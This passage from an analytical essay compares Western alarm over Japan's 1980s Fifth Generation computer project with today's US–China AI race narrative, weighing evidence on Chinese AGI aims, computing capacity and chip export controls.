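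Logic programming was also hard to combine with parallel hardware. An ordinary Prolog program tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. Undoing steps becomes very complicated when many processors work at once. KL1 therefore commits to one rule whose conditions are met and never goes back. This made parallel programs manageable, but it removed the automatic search for a proof that had made logic programming attractive for artificial intelligence.

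In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. This fits Garvey's picture of a project for the public good, but it is weak evidence of what the planners wanted ten years earlier, because by 1992 few companies would have paid for it. JIPDEC (1993) planned two more years of work from April 1993 to spread the technology. In that time programmers wrote a compiler that translated KL1 into the widely used language C, so that the software could run on ordinary machines. ICOT closed in March 1995.

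The Fifth Generation project's most useful result may have been the people it trained. Ishikawa counts about 100 young engineers who worked on it, and the New York Times credited it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands in advanced computer science.

### Unger's predictions

Unger was right that the project would achieve only limited results in artificial intelligence. Weizenbaum and McCarthy had expected something similar in 1983 without referring to kanji, so the limited results support Unger's scepticism about artificial intelligence more than his explanation of Japan's aims. Unger also expected the project to fail to solve the kanji problem. It did fail, but ICOT put so little effort into the problem that the failure is a poor test of his prediction.

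Unger's prediction about the script was wrong. Kana-to-kanji conversion became the normal way to write Japanese on a computer or telephone, and the Japanese did not give up kanji. In 2010 the government lengthened its list of characters for general use from 1,945 to 2,136. Hannas's expectation that successful software would make kanji permanent has held up much better so far. Software companies used large dictionaries and statistics about which words occur together, and let the user choose when the program guessed wrong, so they did not first have to build a machine that understood the text.

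Language models have since removed most of the remaining problem. Current models read and write ordinary Japanese and use the context of a whole passage to choose the right characters. Unger had argued that programmers could never write enough rules to give a computer the necessary knowledge, and in a sense they never did. Developers instead trained the models on enormous quantities of text. His criticism of artificial intelligence built on explicit rules, which ICOT and Feigenbaum both favoured, has therefore held up well, but he was wrong to believe that kanji would remain a serious handicap for computing.

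Unger was also partly right about handwriting. In *Handling Chinese Characters on Computers*, Unger (2024) recalls a 1985 interview with Tadao Kabashima, a word processor enthusiast who had noticed himself forgetting how to write characters by hand. Kabashima was not worried, because he expected people would only need to recognise characters and know their readings. This is roughly what happened in everyday writing. Recognition seems to be enough to keep the script in use, although Unger thought the loss of handwriting would undermine it.

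In his 2024 review essay on three books about Chinese characters and technology, Unger still defends Hisao Yamada's finding that codes without memory aids allow the fastest typing. One of the books, Thomas Mullaney's *The Chinese Computer*, describes a contestant who averaged 221.9 Chinese characters a minute for twenty minutes. He used a code based on the characters' shapes, the sort of memory aid that Yamada thought unnecessary for speed. The example shows that such codes can be very fast, though one champion does not refute Yamada. Unger replies that copying a prepared text is different from composing one, and doubts that the contestant could write and edit his own prose at that speed.

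Unger also acknowledges that most Japanese users now begin by typing in Latin letters, and asks why they do not store data in that form too. He mentions Japan's pension records, where clerks entered the kanji for people's names into computers without recording their readings. Reports from 2007 onward showed that thousands of people who had paid their contributions had trouble proving who they were. The case is a good argument for storing the pronunciation of names but a weak one against kanji, since a database can easily hold both. Unger cites his 1987 book on Yamada's experiments and on how people forget characters. He does not return to the claim about why Japan began the project.

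### Three possible errors

The Western alarm could have been wrong about what Japan intended, what it was able to do, or what would happen if it succeeded.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck exaggerated Japan's real ambitions. MITI wanted to lead in computing and gain bargaining power, but the planning documents do not show a plan for industrial domination. Press coverage made the exaggeration worse. Gaines complained in 1984 that much of it had confused the Fifth Generation project with the National Superspeed Computer Project, a separate MITI programme to build very fast machines for scientific calculation. That programme directly challenged American supercomputer makers, so readers who confused the two would have mistakenly seen the same commercial threat in ICOT's research.

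The error about capability is the best established. People could already have known in 1983 that nobody at ICOT was working on common sense and that predictions of thinking machines had been failing for twenty-five years. Even in its most expensive year, the project cost less than 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research. The project's failure in 1992 does not prove the error, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong and few people in 1983 could have known how quickly ordinary processors would improve.

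Feigenbaum and McCorduck's prediction that Japanese success would reduce the United States to farming was never tested. There were good reasons to doubt it. The American computer industry was still far larger than Japan's, and ICOT published much of its research, so American companies could have used the results. But an early lead might still have been valuable, and the evidence neither supports nor disproves the prediction.

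*The Fifth Generation* therefore exaggerated the threat from Japan, mainly by overstating its abilities and to a lesser degree its aims. Not everyone in the West who worried about Japanese competition made this mistake. Japan's gains in exports and patents were real, and a government could reasonably respond to them without believing that ICOT was about to build intelligent machines.

Western computer scientists were the clearest winners. Gaines wrote in 1984 that the new prestige and funding were "clearly welcome to many in the computing industry". Garvey quotes a participant at a conference on the Strategic Computing Initiative who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money." Garvey writes that Feigenbaum praised the Japanese project in his Tokyo keynote and called for more international collaboration, then went home and toured American computer science departments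 at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey presents this as a plan to revive funding for artificial intelligence. It may have been, but if the project impressed Feigenbaum, he could have both praised it and warned about it in good faith.

Garvey is right that many people who called the Fifth Generation project a failure never judged the Western programmes as strictly, but that doesn't mean the Western money was wasted. ESPRIT and the Strategic Computing Initiative had their own purposes, and research on chips or the training of engineers could be worthwhile whatever ICOT achieved. The case for waste is stronger for expert systems, which Feigenbaum had promoted. Garvey cites the critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who observed in the late 1980s that companies had sold and used these systems, and that the systems had not performed as promised.

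## Whether the case carries over to the United States and China

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead in artificial intelligence by 2030, and Americans began to talk about China much as they had once talked about Japan. The race narrative is the view that AI development is a contest between states that one side will win. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin identifies three beliefs in this narrative. The first is that the two countries are in a decisive race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. The second is that the winner gains a permanent strategic advantage. The third is that the only rational policy is therefore to build as fast as possible and keep chips and technology from China.

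In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites both as examples of the policy it opposes.

### The case that Americans are misreading China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, attacked the story of China racing to superintelligence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

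In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and that the leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They think there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

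Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee much the same in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He said Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. A month earlier, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he had described Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", meaning efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. China leads in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. But it spends far less on computing. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

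Critics of the narrative also point to the people who profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed to American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 opponents of a California bill to require safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Much the same happened in 1983, when Feigenbaum had AI companies of his own and DARPA's director used Japan to win over Congress. Still, people who profit from a warning can be right, and some of those who warn about China don't stand to profit.

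Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, makes the comparison with Japan directly and draws policy lessons from it. However, he only partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's position, because he assumes that the United States and China are now in an arms race. He also writes that Japan's announcement sparked a global AI arms race lasting over a decade. This overstates Japan's role, since ESPRIT and DARPA's programme both had strong causes of their own.

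### The case that this rival is different

Garvey ended his 2018 essay on the Japanese scare by conceding that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". He cited the 2017 plan and China's policy of military-civil fusion, which is meant to let the civilian sector and the armed forces use each other's technology. He described the plan's goal as "world domination in AI by 2030", while Transformer describes it as becoming a world leader. Garvey had criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck for presenting a research programme as a bid for domination, and he may have done something similar here.

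The evidence for a military connection does not depend on how anyone translates the plan. According to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), its researchers have analysed thousands of procurement documents that show the Chinese military trying to buy AI goods and services.

China's ability is also much better established than Japan's was. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Chan gives several reasons why the lead is so short despite this advantage, including efficient designs, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks distillation explains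 only part of the progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

Wang adds that since 2020 China has built nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, against about 200 in the United States. He used to think this kind of strength would win in the long run, but he has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in computing is still widening and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

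Chinese models also have users abroad, whereas hardly anyone outside the ICOT project wanted its software. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. In November 2026, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of such models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work.

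The most detailed evidence that China wants AGI comes from William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst and formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources. He is probably the man who reviewed Unger's book in 1988. Sino-Platonic Papers printed that review under the name "Wm. C. Hannas", and the CSET analyst uses the same name on his reports.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, state that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that the Chinese government shares this goal with companies such as DeepSeek. Their evidence is mostly about institutions. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second institute, led by Peking University, opened in the same zone in 2022 to build a computer simulation of society. Its designers want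 to use the simulation to help govern the city and, according to Hannas and colleagues, also expect it to make the AI more general as it learns. China's main science funding body has issued a guide for AGI research projects.

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China supports robotics both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If so, Chan's distinction between AGI and China's other goals is less clear than it looks. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, believes that true AGI has to interact with the physical world, so a robot programme could serve both purposes. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* says that Chinese scholars work under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". Johnson (2025) makes the strongest claim of the three in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's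 AI Strategy*, calling AGI "a top-priority project" in the Communist Party's technology planning.

CSET and Transformer have both taken money from the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, so funding does not explain why they disagree.

### What Chinese policy says and pays for

Much of the disagreement is about how to read a few documents. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, while Johnson treats it as part of a push for AGI that began in Beijing and the provinces in 2020. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, however, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this cautious and noncommittal. Hannas and colleagues had already interpreted similar official language about multiple paths as a commitment to try several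 routes to AGI at once.

Translation is part of the difficulty, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean a machine that equals people at most intellectual work, or just a system with uses in many industries. This ambiguity can't explain all of Hannas's evidence, because some of the Chinese researchers he cites say they want AI with a human-like mind.

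Outsiders have to work from such wording because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, they have no access to Beijing's internal deliberations. Unger was in the same position with Japan and mistook a minor aim for the main one, and Hannas may be making that mistake with AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's side risks a different mistake when it relies on what the AI+ Initiative leaves out, since a plan for getting factories and hospitals to use AI has little reason to discuss long-term research.

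Spending is usually better evidence of what a government wants. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI on the American model would need. But China cannot buy all the chips it wants. Chan himself attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to shortages of computing power and capital, so the low spending may reflect what Chinese companies can afford and obtain more than what they want.

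The think tank CNAS takes a middle position in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. This view fits the evidence best. The Chinese state pays for AGI research and several Chinese companies hope to build AGI, but the government does not seem to have organised its policy around building it first.

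### Whether aims matter once the ability exists

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and an army can use a capable model whatever its developers intended. Chan agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about the aims and still supports strict controls on technology for the Chinese military. Aims can also change quickly. If China's leaders decided next year that AGI was urgent, they would already have the power stations, the engineers and a government used to concentrating resources on large projects. Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have made a similar argument about Japan, but Japan did not have the ability.

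Aims matter more for the belief that the first country to reach AGI will win for good. People who hold this belief can justify skipping safety work to save a few months, since losing would be permanent. The argument is much weaker if the other country is not trying to get there first or could soon catch up. In a passage carried by the Lowy Institute, Wang doubts that there is a finish line. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also deny that the competition is a race. CNAS points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost.

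Rendall and colleagues are more worried that the first country might gain a decisive advantage, but they still oppose racing. They argue that a race could start a war, because each side would fear a sudden shift in power, and that it would leave less time to learn how to control superintelligent machines. If people lost control of such machines, it would not matter which country had built them. The United States can therefore guard against Chinese military AI without accepting that it must be first to AGI whatever the risks.

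### Whether acting on the narrative creates the race

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays published at Cambridge in which a group of British experts gives the same warning.

Computer chips provide the best evidence for this. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set out to lead in all the industry's major segments by 2030. Chan argues that American restrictions, first under Trump and then under Biden in 2022 and 2023, made the effort far more urgent. Before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent. Chan calls the present effort "Manhattan Project-like", the phrase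 that the American commission had used for its AGI proposal. Fear of Chinese AGI was one reason for Biden's controls, so in this case the narrative helped to produce a large state programme. Chan acknowledges that the controls have also slowed Chinese AI in the short term, and their supporters may reasonably think that this outweighs the added urgency of China's effort.

There is less evidence that the narrative has harmed cooperation. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, though this is only one person's remark. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to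 set up a channel for further talks, so the narrative has not made diplomacy impossible.

The 1980s provide little support for this argument. Japan did not respond to the Western programmes by speeding up its own. It also depended on the United States for its defence, so it had much less reason than China has to see American technology as a danger.

### What one case can support

| | Japan, 1982 | China, 2026 |
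|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Lead in computer technology and build machines that reason | Lead in AI by 2030, spread it through the economy and explore paths to general AI |
| Military link | None in the project | Military-civil fusion; the armed forces buy AI |
| Alliance with the United States | Treaty ally | None; strategic rival |
| Demonstrated capability | A ten-year plan and about forty researchers | Models six to nine months behind the American ones |
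| Openness of results | ICOT published its research | Companies release many leading models with open weights |

People who were alarmed about Japan were wrong mainly about what it could do. That mistake is much harder to make about China, since anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. The Japanese case is therefore an awkward precedent for Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that Americans misunderstand what China wants. It would be a better precedent if Unger's account were right, but the planning documents give that account little support.

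The two cases are most alike in what people predicted would happen if the rival succeeded. Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the leader in knowledge processing to dominate world industry, and some Americans now expect the first country with AGI to dominate the world, though neither prediction has been tested.

The Fifth Generation case can show that a mistake is possible and how people came to make it. In 1983, experts and politicians mistook an ambitious foreign research plan for an imminent danger, although they could have found out how limited the work was. But a single case can't show how often such alarms are false. Estimating that would require counting many alarms, including justified ones, as well as dangers that nobody noticed in time. Writers also choose this case partly because the project failed, so it isn't a random example.

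The United States made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic bomb and underestimated its rival. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. About ten years later American politicians overestimated the same rival, warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. Americans may already have underestimated China too. Hannas and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's success showed the gap in AI was narrower than people had imagined, and that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking China's progress.
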